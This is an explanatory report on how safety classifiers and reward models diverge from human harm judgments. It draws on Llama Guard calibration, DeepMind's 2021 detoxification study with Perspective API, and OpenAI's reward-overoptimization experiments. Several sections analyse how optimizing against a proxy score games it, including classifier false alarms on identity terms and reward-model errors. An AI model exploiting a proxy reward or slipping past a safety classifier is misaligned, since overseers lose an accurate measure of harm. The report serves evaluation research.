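# Measuring the gap between safety classifiers and human judgments of harm

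## Proxies, gold labels and the harm each misses

A safety classifier is a program that estimates how likely a piece of text is to be harmful. Companies that build chatbots use safety classifiers to block dangerous requests and to screen answers before users see them. Some also use them to train the chatbot to give fewer harmful answers. Researchers use them to measure harm by running the chatbot on a few thousand prompts, scoring every answer and reporting the share that the classifier flagged.

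A classifier's count of harmful answers is unreliable if the same classifier was already used to filter those answers or to train the model that wrote them. If a developer discards every answer that a classifier flags, the classifier will find no harm in the rest, even if some of those answers are harmful. Researchers therefore score the same answers again with a stronger classifier or a panel of people, called the gold judge, and treat its verdicts, called gold labels, as the truth. The classifier used for filtering or training is called the proxy. A gold judge can also be wrong, and the accuracy of the measurement depends heavily on how often it is.

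### How a guard model scores text

Most recent safety classifiers are language models, known as guard models. Meta's Llama Guard established the usual design in December 2023. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) took a general language model with seven billion parameters and trained it further on prompts and responses labelled by hand by Meta's in-house red team, a group that tries to provoke models into misbehaving. The input has four parts: a list of harm categories with descriptions, an instruction to judge either the user's message or the chatbot's reply, the conversation, and the required output format. The model outputs "safe" or "unsafe", and follows "unsafe" with the codes of the violated categories.

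The probability comes from the step just before that word appears. A language model gives every token in its vocabulary (a token is a word or a piece of one) a number called a logit, and higher logits mean likelier tokens. To score a text, one ignores all the tokens except the two labels. If u is the logit of "unsafe" and s the logit of "safe", the usual conversion, which Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, write out in general form, is

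P(unsafe) = e^u / (e^u + e^s)

Only the difference between the logits matters. Equal logits give 0.5, and a lead of 2 for "unsafe" gives 0.88.

Developers compute the score in different ways. *Granite Guardian* (2024) adds up the probabilities of the leading tokens that contain "yes", does the same for "no", and compares the sums. *ShieldGemma 2* (2025) divides the log-likelihoods by a temperature and adds a small constant that pulls the result toward 0.5. A score of 0.8 from one guard model therefore may not mean the same as 0.8 from another.

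A score of 0.8 need not mean an 80% chance of harm. Liu and colleagues tested nine guard models on 12 datasets and found that several, including Llama Guard, made most of their predictions with over 90% confidence. They measured expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy. The best model for judging prompts had an average error of 14.4 points, and the best for judging responses had one of 11.4. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) report a similar error of 13.8 points for Qwen3Guard, a newer guard model from 2025. They attribute this to training that rewards a guard model only for getting one verdict token right, so that it can learn to react to a telling phrase and neglect the rest. In one of their examples, moving the words "credit card details" elsewhere in the prompt flipped the verdict.

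Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", for text whose harmfulness depends on context or on whose policy applies (Qwen Team, 2025, *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*). Anyone who reports a harm rate from Qwen3Guard has to decide whether to count those cases as harmful.

### Filter, ranking and reward

*Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) describes moderation as estimating the probability that content violates a policy, then comparing it with a cutoff to reach a decision. A guard model used this way is a filter that keeps some of the chatbot's answers from reaching the user without changing the chatbot.

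The score can also rank answers. In best-of-N sampling, the chatbot writes N responses to the same prompt and the system keeps the one that a scoring model ranks highest, for instance the one with the lowest probability of "unsafe". Systems often combine filtering and ranking. In *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026), a guard model discards responses that score below a safety threshold, and a separate reward model picks the one it scores highest for quality from the rest.

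In reinforcement learning, the chatbot writes responses, each response receives a numerical reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the chatbot's parameters so that high-reward responses become more likely. A guard score is easy to convert into a reward. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) uses one minus the probability of harm. The Qwen Team tried a coarser reward, which is 1 if Qwen3Guard labels both the chatbot's reasoning and its answer safe, and 0 otherwise.

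Researchers often measure how much optimization a method has applied by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimized model and the starting model. They take responses from the optimized model, divide each response's probability under that model by its probability under the starting model, and average the logarithms of these ratios. A divergence of zero means nothing has changed. For best-of-N, the divergence is given by log N − (N − 1)/N, which is about 1.8 for N = 16 and 5.9 for N = 1,000. Reinforcement learning has no such formula, so researchers estimate the divergence from samples. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-N does. KL is therefore a poor measure for comparing different methods, though it works fairly well for comparing two runs of the same method.

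### Why an optimized score stops being neutral

Gao and colleagues frame the problem with Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." This can happen when a classifier is used as a filter. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, 200 of them harmful, and a classifier flags 180 of the harmful ones and nothing else. Its estimate of the harmful share is 18%, close to the true 20%. If the flagged answers are then filtered out, 20 of the remaining 820 are harmful, or 2.4%, but the classifier's estimate is 0%. The classifier hasn't changed, but its sensitivity, the share of harmful answers it flags, has dropped from 90% to zero because the filter removed every harmful answer it could detect.

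Ranking and training can make this worse, because they favour high scores and some high scores are mistakes. Gao and colleagues give a simple model in which the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent random noise. Picking the answer with the highest proxy score then selects for both a high gold score and high noise, in proportion to how much each varies, so if they vary equally, half of the gain in proxy score is a gain in gold score.

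That is the mild case, in which more optimization still brings some true improvement. It assumes that the noise has the same properties however strong the optimization is. But a classifier was trained on a certain range of texts, and optimization can move the chatbot's answers outside that range, where the link between proxy and gold may weaken or break. Gao and colleagues give this as the reason their gold scores began to fall while the proxy's scores kept rising.

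### The two-by-two table

Every output that both judges have scored falls into one of four cells, but papers name these cells inconsistently. Wachi and colleagues use "positive" to mean accepted, so they call a harmful response that the filter accepts a false positive. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of automated judges, uses "positive" to mean that an attack on the chatbot succeeded, so a false positive is a harmless response that a judge flagged. The terms "false pass" (harmful by gold, passed by the proxy) and "false alarm" (harmless by gold, flagged by the proxy) avoid this confusion.

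Take 10,000 outputs, of which the gold judge finds 60 harmful. The proxy flags 50, and 30 of those are among the 60.

| | Harmful by gold | Harmless by gold | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy flags | 30 (hits) | 20 (false alarms) | 50 |
| Proxy passes | 30 (false passes) | 9,920 | 9,950 |
| Total | 60 | 9,940 | 10,000 |

The gold judge's harm rate is 0.6% and the proxy's is 0.5%. The harm gap, gold rate minus proxy rate, is only 0.1 percentage points, even though the proxy missed half of the harmful outputs. The passed-harm rate, false passes divided by all outputs scored, is 0.3% (30 in 10,000), three times the gap.

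The algebra is short. The gold rate counts hits plus false passes. The proxy's rate counts hits plus false alarms. Subtract one from the other and the hits drop out:

harm gap = (false passes − false alarms) / all outputs

The two kinds of error therefore cancel. With ten more false alarms, the proxy would flag 60 outputs and the gap would be zero, but the same 30 harmful outputs would still get through. With thirty more, the proxy would appear to overstate harm. A small gap is therefore weak evidence that a filter works, and a paper that reports only the two harm rates leaves out how many harmful outputs the filter misses, which a user of the filter would want to know.

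Overall agreement is no better as a summary. The judges agree on 9,950 of the 10,000 outputs (99.5%), but a program that passed every output would agree with the gold judge on 99.4%.

Error rates also depend on the denominator. Both errors in the formula are shares of all outputs, but the usual false-alarm rate divides by the harmless outputs only, here 20 of 9,940. The two false-alarm figures are nearly equal when harm is rare, but on a test set that is half harmful the usual rate is double the other. Lee and colleagues' passed-harm rate is narrower than the one above because it counts only harmful responses that the judge passes with high confidence. It divides by all responses to harmful prompts.

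### Three distances

The table compares the proxy with the gold judge, but people usually want to know how far the proxy is from real harm. That also depends on how far the gold judge is from a panel of people, and how far the panel's verdict is from the harm one cares about.

When the gold judge is a classifier, its disagreement with a human panel can outweigh everything else. Suppose the gold judge in the example disagrees with a careful human panel on just 1% of outputs. That is 100 outputs, more than the 60 it found harmful, so all 60 could in principle be mistakes. A small sample of human labels can be used to correct a judge's harm rate, provided the sample gives a precise estimate of how often the judge errs in each direction.

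Human judgments of harm also vary. Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PluriHarms*, had 100 people rate the same 150 prompts for harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 100. Raters disagreed most on prompts of middling to high harm, and their disagreement followed patterns. For instance, those with more experience of online toxicity gave higher ratings. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, analysed that dataset and one other, and found that removing raters who answered inconsistently flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026), in *Paved with True Intents*, collected new human labels for prompts from WildGuardMix, a dataset used to train guard models. The new labels matched the old ones 72% of the time, and agreement between the new annotators was moderate (a Cohen's kappa of 0.55, where 0 is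 chance and 1 is perfect). Ferrao and colleagues picked prompts that classifiers found hard, and PluriHarms focuses heavily on borderline cases, so these figures overstate disagreement on ordinary traffic. But borderline text may make up much of what remains after a filter removes the obvious cases.

Even when human labellers all agree, they are judging text, not the harm that results from its use. The labellers in *A Coin Flip for Safety* rated whether the chatbot complied with a harmful request, so malicious code that would never run could still count as harmful. That definition is reasonable for studying refusals, but it doesn't measure what an attacker could do with the answer. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) argues for measuring "harmful capability uplift", the advantage that a determined user gains from a model over what search engines, open documents and ordinary software already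 offer.

Measuring uplift takes an experiment on people. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory to attempt tasks that model the making of a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use leading chatbots with the safety classifiers switched off, and the rest had only the internet. In the chatbot group, 5.2% finished the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the others. The difference was not significant, though the chatbot group tended to get further through the steps. The models date from mid-2025, and stronger ones may help more. The trial did not rate the chatbots' answers for harm, so we cannot tell from it how far a panel's ratings would have differed from the measured uplift. It does show why judging text is a doubtful substitute for measuring uplift, because the largest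 apparent benefit was in cell culture, a routine laboratory skill that few panels would flag advice about.

A synthetic setup uses a classifier as the gold judge and has no human labels, so it measures only the distance between the proxy and the gold judge. Gao and colleagues ran the first well-known experiment of this kind, with a reward model in place of human raters. They list as their main limitation that their setting leaves out the mismatch between labels and what people actually want.

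### Nested and independent judges

The gap between a proxy and its gold judge also depends on how the two are related. In a nested design, the proxy learns from the gold judge's labels. Gao and colleagues had a large reward model label pairs of responses and trained smaller proxies on the results. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) similarly trains small guard classifiers on the outputs of Llama Guard 3, which is also its baseline for comparison. Nesting makes disagreement easy to interpret, because the gold judge defines the target and any disagreement is the proxy's failure to learn it. However, the proxy can inherit the gold judge's mistakes, and it would still score perfectly if it copied all of them.

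An independent design uses two classifiers that different teams built from different data. This is closer to how developers work, but disagreements are harder to interpret because they can come from errors or from differences in policy. Llama Guard's written policy on self-harm treats any reply to a person who expresses suicidal intent as inappropriate unless it links to health resources. Qwen3Guard's policy covers content that encourages self-harm or details methods. A supportive reply without a link therefore violates only Llama Guard's policy. It would appear in the table as a false alarm or a false pass, depending on which model the experimenter had named gold, even though both classifiers had applied their own policies correctly.

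Some experiments fall between the designs. The Qwen Team trained a chatbot against Qwen3Guard and graded it with two other judges, to avoid using the same judge for training and grading. One of the two was a version of the large model Qwen3-235B, and a version of the same model had helped label Qwen3Guard's training data.

Classifiers that were built separately can also make the same mistakes. Lee and colleagues checked Jev, a commercial safety judge, against human labels and found 30 harmful responses that it had confidently passed. Llama Guard 3, from a different company, confidently passed 15 of the same 30. If the two models' errors had been independent, the overlap would have been about 3. In a two-by-two table with one of these models as proxy and the other as gold, those 15 responses would be counted with the outputs that both models label harmless, which nobody has a reason to check.

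## Human raters against Perspective API after detoxification (2021)

*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind, 2021) describes an early experiment that used human ratings as the gold standard. The researchers tried several ways to stop a language model from writing toxic text. They drove the automatic toxicity score close to zero, then asked people to rate the text.

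The automatic score came from Perspective API, a classifier that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw has offered for free since 2017. It takes a short text and returns a toxicity score between 0 and 1. Jigsaw built it for online comments and defines toxicity as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language that is likely to make people leave a discussion. This definition is much narrower than the policies of recent guard models. It leaves out politely worded instructions for building a weapon, for example, and Welbl and colleagues mention false medical advice as another harm it doesn't cover.

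The language model had 1.4 billion parameters and was trained on C4, a collection of about 365 million web documents. It continued the text it was given, rather than replying to it as a chatbot would.

### Three interventions, three classifiers

Welbl and colleagues first tried cleaning the training data. They scored the documents in C4 with Perspective, dropped those above a cutoff and trained a new model on the rest. Cutoffs of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 left 85%, 57% and 22% of the documents. These cutoffs are much stricter than the 0.7 to 0.9 they consider advisable for moderating comments, so the filter also removed many documents whose toxicity was uncertain from their Perspective scores.

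They also filtered the model's outputs with their own classifier, based on BERT, an older and smaller kind of language model. The system used a form of best-of-N sampling, drawing up to four continuations and stopping at the first with a toxicity score below 0.01. If none qualified, it returned the one with the lowest score.

The last method, Plug and Play Language Models (PPLM), steers the model as it generates text. A small linear classifier predicts toxicity from the model's internal activations. Before each new token, PPLM adjusts the activations to lower this prediction, with a KL-divergence penalty for moving too far from the model's original output.

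Welbl and colleagues filtered outputs with a BERT classifier so that Perspective would not both filter and grade them. However, they did use Perspective both to filter the training data and to grade the resulting model, because it matched the automatic evaluation most closely. The BERT and PPLM classifiers were not fully independent of Perspective either. Both were trained on labelled comments released by Jigsaw, so they may well share some of Perspective's mistakes.

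### Automatic scores close to zero

The automatic evaluation used *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), a benchmark by Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues. They collected 100,000 sentences from web pages, 25,000 from each quarter of Perspective's toxicity scale, and cut each sentence in half, using the first half as a prompt. A model generates 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each prompt, and the "probability of toxicity" is the share of prompts for which at least one continuation scores above 0.5. In the unprompted version, the model generates text without a prompt.

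Welbl and colleagues reported these probabilities of toxicity, with "toxic" prompts being those that themselves score above 0.5:

| Model | Unprompted | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.16 | 0.87 | 0.44 |
| Training data filtered at 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| Outputs filtered | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| Both filters | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Both filters and PPLM | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

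The metric uses only the highest-scoring of 25 texts, which makes a small rate per text look large. If the unprompted texts are independent draws, a probability of 0.16 means that about 0.7% of single texts score above 0.5. The 0.00 is rounded, so the true probability is below 0.005, which corresponds to fewer than about one text in 5,000. Because PPLM is slow, Welbl and colleagues tested that combination on only 10,000 unprompted texts, so Perspective flagged at most about two of them.

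At that level they doubted that further improvement in the score would mean anything, since the score came from an imperfect classifier. Gehman and colleagues had already found some reason for doubt when they compared Perspective with their own judgments on 100 texts written by people and 100 by GPT-2, an earlier language model that had not been optimized to lower its score. Agreement was 88% on the human texts and 80% on GPT-2's.

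### The human study

The human study covered the unmodified model and seven versions with one or more interventions. Welbl and colleagues prepared 300 texts for each, with continuations of up to 100 tokens that ended at a sentence boundary. The earlier 20-token continuations had often given too little context to judge, and cutting text at a fixed length sometimes left a word fragment that looked like an insult.

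Forty-nine contractors rated the texts, with at least three rating each one. They saw the prompt and the continuation and judged whether the continuation added to the toxicity, choosing from "very toxic", "toxic", "not toxic" and "not sure". Welbl and colleagues discarded the "not sure" ratings, which were about 1%. They counted "not toxic" as 0 and both toxic labels as 1, then averaged the ratings for each text.

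Annotators agreed only modestly with one another. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.49 for the unmodified model's texts and 0.48 across all models. The annotators' instructions left several questions open, such as whether sarcasm, quoted abuse or neutral reporting of violence should count as toxic. One continuation, which reported that a motorbike had struck and killed a man, received three ratings of "not toxic", two of "toxic" and two of "unsure".

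These labels can still serve as a gold standard for a limited purpose. The annotators followed a lightly adapted version of Perspective's own labelling instructions, so they and the classifier applied roughly the same idea of toxicity, and a disagreement between them is unlikely to be just a difference in policy. However, the annotators also saw the prompt, while Perspective scored only the continuation. If a prompt says that poor people don't deserve to live and the model adds "in nice houses", the continuation counts as toxic under the instructions, although those three words are harmless on their own. Perspective's score would miss that.

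### Oversampling by score

A random sample of 300 texts from a detoxified model would have contained very few with high Perspective scores. Welbl and colleagues therefore generated 100 continuations per prompt and scored each continuation together with its prompt. They drew 35% of the sample from texts scoring below 0.25, 35% from 0.25 to 0.5, 15% from 0.5 to 0.75 and 15% from 0.75 upwards. A quarter of the texts came from toxic prompts.

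The researchers limited texts with Perspective API scores above 0.5 to 30% of the total to protect the annotators. Even so, in repeated surveys, 62% of annotators said at least once that the work was harder on their well-being than similar tasks without toxic text.

The plain average of such a sample would greatly overstate toxicity, because high scores are far more common in it than in the model's real output. Weighting corrects for this. The usual method is to take the average rating in each bin, multiply it by that bin's share of all the model's outputs, and add up the results:

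estimated toxicity = Σ (bin's share of outputs × average human rating in bin)

### Toxicity fell, and the remaining flags were mostly wrong

By this weighted measure, optimizing against the classifiers brought real improvement, as in the mild case of Goodhart's law. With few exceptions, models with lower average Perspective scores also had lower average human ratings.

Among the texts that Perspective still scored above 0.75, however, annotators considered fewer toxic as the interventions got stronger, and after strong interventions most were false alarms. Perspective gave a score of 0.90 to a description of a refreshing Belgian-style ale, written by a model with both filters, and 0.95 to an advertisement for double bass and bassoon lessons.

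There is little evidence about the most extreme texts, because Welbl and colleagues could find only three for the top bin with all three interventions combined. Perspective also did not get steadily worse overall. Its rank correlation with the human ratings fell from 0.49 for the unmodified model to 0.30 after filtering the training data at 0.05, and to 0.17 after filtering the outputs as well. But adding PPLM brought it back to 0.49, and with PPLM alone it was 0.59.

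A rising share of false alarms doesn't require a worse classifier. Both Gehman and colleagues and Welbl and colleagues treated a Perspective score as the probability that a text is toxic. But according to Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Jigsaw's documentation describes scores normalized on a dataset that is half toxic and half non-toxic. A score s is then a probability only where half the texts are toxic. If a share h of the texts is toxic, and toxic and harmless texts otherwise resemble those in Jigsaw's dataset, Bayes' rule gives

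odds of being toxic = s/(1 − s) × h/(1 − h)

A score of 0.9 multiplies the odds that a text is toxic by 9. If 10% of a model's texts are toxic, the resulting odds are even, so half the texts with that score are false alarms. If an intervention lowers the share to 1%, the odds fall to 1 to 11, and about 92% are false alarms, even though the classifier hasn't changed.

Filtering can further raise the share of flagged texts that are harmless. When a model has an output filter, the texts that reach the annotators have usually received a very low score from the BERT classifier. If Perspective scores one of them above 0.75, the two classifiers disagree, and such disagreements will include a disproportionate number of Perspective's errors. The human study can't separate this effect from that of the falling base rate. The cause matters little to anyone trying to reduce the score further, because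 most of the remaining flagged texts are harmless either way.

### Texts that mention gay people

Many of the suspect flags involved identity terms. The word "gay" appeared in 0.7% of all the unmodified model's texts, but in 4.1% of those that scored above 0.5. For the model with training data filtered at 0.05, it appeared in 30.2% of the texts that scored above 0.5. The share of these high-scoring texts that mentioned "muslim" was 3.9% for the unmodified model and 11.7% for the filtered one. The filtered model produced fewer high-scoring texts, so the larger shares don't mean that it wrote about gay people or Muslims more often.

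One of the researchers read 50 of these texts, chosen at random, and judged 32% to be false alarms, 34% toxic and 34% unclear. This is a rough check by one person, but the split is much more even than one might expect from the 30.2%.

The likely cause is the labelled comments that toxicity classifiers learn from. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, point out that a lot of abuse is aimed at minorities, so words for minorities often appear in toxic comments. Annotators who don't know African-American English also tend to mistake it for toxic language. A classifier can learn both associations, and a model trained or steered with it then avoids the words and the dialect along with the abuse. Xu and colleagues measured this with perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns a text a lower probability. After PPLM, perplexity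 rose by a factor of 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-aligned English and by a factor of 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minorities.

Welbl and colleagues found the same pattern in their own model. Filtering the training data made the model worse at predicting every kind of text they tested, especially text about women compared with text about men, and African-American English compared with White-aligned English. With the strictest cutoff, the model predicted web text about as well as an unfiltered model less than a third of its size. Pushing the automatic score lower therefore made the model worse at predicting text, even where people saw little toxicity left to remove.

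### Harm among the low scores

Oversampling texts with high scores works well for studying false alarms but poorly for finding false passes, which have low scores. Only 105 of the 300 texts in each setting came from the lowest bin, which holds nearly all of a detoxified model's output, so each label in that bin represents a very large number of texts.

Suppose that 98% of a model's outputs score below 0.25. Annotators label 300 texts in the proportions that Welbl and colleagues used, and find 30 toxic ones, none of them in the lowest bin:

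| Perspective score | Share of outputs | Texts labelled | Toxic | Contribution to estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | 98% | 105 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 1.5% | 105 | 5 | 0.07 points |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.4% | 45 | 10 | 0.09 points |
| 0.75 and above | 0.1% | 45 | 15 | 0.03 points |
| Total | 100% | 300 | 30 | 0.19% |

The estimated toxicity rate is 0.19%, and Perspective, with a cutoff of 0.5, appears to catch 63% of the toxic texts. If one of the 105 texts in the lowest bin had been toxic, it would have added 98%/105, or 0.93 percentage points, to the estimated rate, as much as 420 toxic texts in the top bin would. The estimate would have risen to 1.13%, and Perspective's apparent sensitivity would have dropped to 11%.

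Even one annotator can do this. Welbl and colleagues averaged the ratings, so a "toxic" rating from one of three annotators counts as a third of a toxic text. In the lowest bin, that adds 0.31 points, more than the other 30 toxic texts combined. These annotators agreed only loosely, so such votes are bound to occur.

Finding no toxic texts in the lowest bin isn't very reassuring either. If 1% of the texts there were toxic, a sample of 105 would still contain no toxic texts about 35% of the time.

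Medical researchers know the problem from screening tests, where doctors mostly biopsy patients who test positive. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an example with 500 patients. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy. If one of the 40 has cancer, the corrected sensitivity of the scan is 87%, and if two do, it is 77%. In the paper's simulations, the precision of the estimate depended mainly on how many missed cases the study found. Verifying 60% of all patients instead of 10% didn't help when the extra biopsies went to people with high test results.

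The same loss of precision probably affected the DeepMind study. In a smaller test with tweets as prompts, annotators rated 100 texts per setting. Filtering the training data at 0.05 lowered average human toxicity from 0.11 to 0.02 for prompts in African-American English, and from 0.10 to 0.04 for prompts in White-aligned English. The standard errors after filtering were 0.03 and 0.04, about twice what a random sample of 100 texts would give at those rates. Welbl and colleagues concluded that toxicity was similar for the two dialects, although Perspective still showed a gap (a probability of toxicity of 0.22 against 0.14). The human ratings do not support a gap, but their standard errors are too large to rule one out, or to distinguish no remaining toxicity from several percent.

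Comparing texts in pairs avoids the weights, but it ranks models without giving a toxicity rate for any of them. In *DEXPERTS*, Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021) drew 120 non-toxic prompts at random and had people choose the less toxic of two continuations from different models. To estimate a rate, it is better to label many more low-scoring texts or, as in some later audits, to use a second judge to help choose which ones to label.

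### Perspective API since 2021

Nobody can now repeat the automatic half of the experiment exactly, because Jigsaw has since changed Perspective, often without notice. For *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023), Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues rescored the same prompts from RealToxicityPrompts in February 2023 and found that the number above 0.5 had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676. When they rescored the outputs of one detoxification method, published only months earlier, its average worst-case toxicity dropped from 33.2% to 23.6%.

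This also weakens one of the 2021 comparisons. Welbl and colleagues reported a 6-fold improvement on toxic prompts and a 17-fold improvement on non-toxic prompts over the best earlier method, but they took the earlier figures from the 2020 paper instead of rescoring the texts. Any change to Perspective between the two rounds of scoring would have affected these ratios. The comparison between their own models is more reliable, as is the finding about false alarms, which uses human labels for texts with known scores.

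Jigsaw will shut down Perspective after December 31, 2026, and is offering no help with moving to another tool, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study Perspective, including 61 that used it to evaluate language models and 29 that used it to filter training data. They have published Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, which they recommend using only for comparison with older work. For new evaluations, they recommend human labels where possible, or calibrated classifiers whose weights anyone can download. The most widely used open alternative, Detoxify, was trained on labeled comments from Jigsaw's public competitions, so switching to it would not remove the errors that come from those labels.

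## The reward-model experiment that replaced human raters with a gold model (2022)

The DeepMind study had human ratings for only 300 texts per model, too few to tell how much toxicity remained. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI wanted to trace how true quality changes as optimization gets stronger. That takes far more ratings, so they used a large reward model as the gold judge. Most later work on the problem uses the same design.

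A reward model is a language model that outputs a score for a response instead of more text. It learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt, each with a label for the better one. If it gives two responses the scores r₁ and r₂, the predicted probability that a rater prefers the first is

P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(r₂ − r₁))

The score stands for general quality. Harm affects it only as far as the raters disliked harmful answers.

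### Training proxies on the gold model's labels

The gold model had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, OpenAI's project to make GPT-3 follow instructions. The chatbot was a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters, trained on answers that people had written. It produced pairs of responses to the same prompts, and the gold model scored both. Gao and colleagues labelled the response with the higher gold score as the better one, however small the difference. They had also tried drawing the labels at random, with probabilities based on the gold model's confidence, but the results were noisier.

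This gave the researchers 100,000 comparisons. They held out 10% for testing and trained proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They dropped two smaller proxies because these did little better than chance.

These labels don't record the gold model's confidence. A 51% preference gets the same label as a 99% preference, so the proxies' probabilities are wrong. After the experiments, the researchers corrected this by multiplying each proxy's scores by a constant, chosen to match its probabilities as closely as possible to the gold model's on held-out pairs. They also shifted all scores so that the starting chatbot averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1, so a gold score of 1 is one standard deviation above the starting chatbot's average.

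They then optimized the chatbot against each proxy, either with best-of-N or with reinforcement learning, and had the gold model score the results.

### The curves and their peak

Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting chatbot. They chose KL mostly because earlier work had used it.

For best-of-N, they calculated KL with the formula introduced earlier, log N − (N − 1)/N. The formula can be derived by ranking all the responses a chatbot might give to a prompt by proxy score. If u is the share of responses that a given response beats, then u is spread evenly between 0 and 1 for a random response and has the density N·u^(N−1) for the best of N. Averaging the logarithm of this density over the winning responses gives the formula.

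The derivation assumes that no two responses tie. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) explains that in general the formula is only an upper bound on the true divergence, which levels off if the chatbot has few possible answers.

Two simple curves fitted the gold scores:

best-of-N: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets how quickly the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly further optimization pulls it back down. The researchers chose the best-of-N curve using data up to N = 1,000, then ran a new experiment up to N = 60,000 and found that the curve predicted the results well. The reinforcement learning curve can't be right near the start, where its slope is infinite, but the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated worse.

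The best-of-N curve peaks where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero. That is at d = α/2β, where the gold score is α²/4β. (One caption in the paper gives α/2β as the maximum score, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) With the round numbers α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, or a KL of 4, which corresponds to an N of about 147:

| N | KL | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
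| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.4 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.2 | 0.66 |

Most of the gain in gold score comes from the first 16 samples. Increasing the number of samples from 147 to 60,000 takes 400 times as much compute and loses a third of the gain, even though the proxy's score keeps rising. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at a distance of d = e^(α/β − 1), where the gold score is βd.

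Larger proxies and more training data both led to higher peak gold scores, although proxies of any size barely beat chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Collecting four times as many comparisons helped, but repeating the same ones four times didn't. A chatbot with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than the smaller one because it started from better answers, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL. Penalizing KL during reinforcement learning had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early.

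### What a gold model buys

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with openly available models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* and found similar trends. For best-of-N, they generated 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and scored them all with the proxy and the gold model, which took about 700 hours on A100 graphics processors. A person rating those 12.5 million answers at one minute each would need about 100 working years.

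Scoring every answer makes it possible to calculate the whole curve from one set of samples. Suppose there are M answers to a prompt, sorted from the lowest proxy score to the highest. The answer in place i wins a random draw of N if the other N − 1 all come from the i − 1 answers below it, which has the probability

C(i − 1, N − 1) / C(M, N)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Weighting the gold scores by these probabilities gives the expected gold score for any N up to M. Human raters could get by with far fewer labels if they saw only the winning answers, but they would have to start again with every new proxy.

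A gold model also gives the same text the same score every time, and anyone with its weights can repeat the measurement years later, which is no longer possible for the Perspective scores of 2021.

### What a gold model assumes

The usual justification for replacing human raters with a gold model is that a large reward model is too complicated for a small one to capture fully, just as human preferences are too complicated for a reward model to capture fully. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a small model imitating a large one as a simulation of a large model imitating people.

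The gold model doesn't have to be right about quality for a study of how an imperfect copy fails when optimized against. Any target that is hard enough to learn will do, and the peaks in gold score and the effect of proxy size are findings about copying. Measuring how good or harmful the final answers really are, however, requires a gold model that makes roughly the same errors as people, or whose errors are too small to matter.

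One example in the paper gives some reason to doubt the gold model as a substitute for human raters. The prompt is a riddle: what is full of holes but still holds water? With N = 10, the proxy picked "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. With N = 100, it picked an answer about a tornado, which scored −0.34. With N = 30,000, it picked a wordy answer about potholes damaging vehicles, which scored 0.55, higher than the sponge. Most people would surely prefer the sponge. This is a single prompt, but an error like this appears as an improvement in the gold curve.

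Such errors may become more common as optimization gets stronger, because the gold model also learned from a limited range of texts. If the gold model overrates the same answers as the proxy, true quality peaks earlier and lower than the gold score does. The proxies and the gold model were all versions of GPT-3, which makes shared errors more likely. Gao and colleagues warned that correlation between reward models might keep their results from applying in real settings.

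More recent experiments have the same problem, though some test for it. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) uses the average of two reward models from different families, Llama and Qwen, as its gold score. The two models' scores had a correlation of 0.925, and a separate judge agreed with the gold score on 87% of the pairs it decided. This is reassuring about ordinary answers, but the correlation was measured on reference outputs rather than heavily optimized ones, where shared errors would do the most damage.

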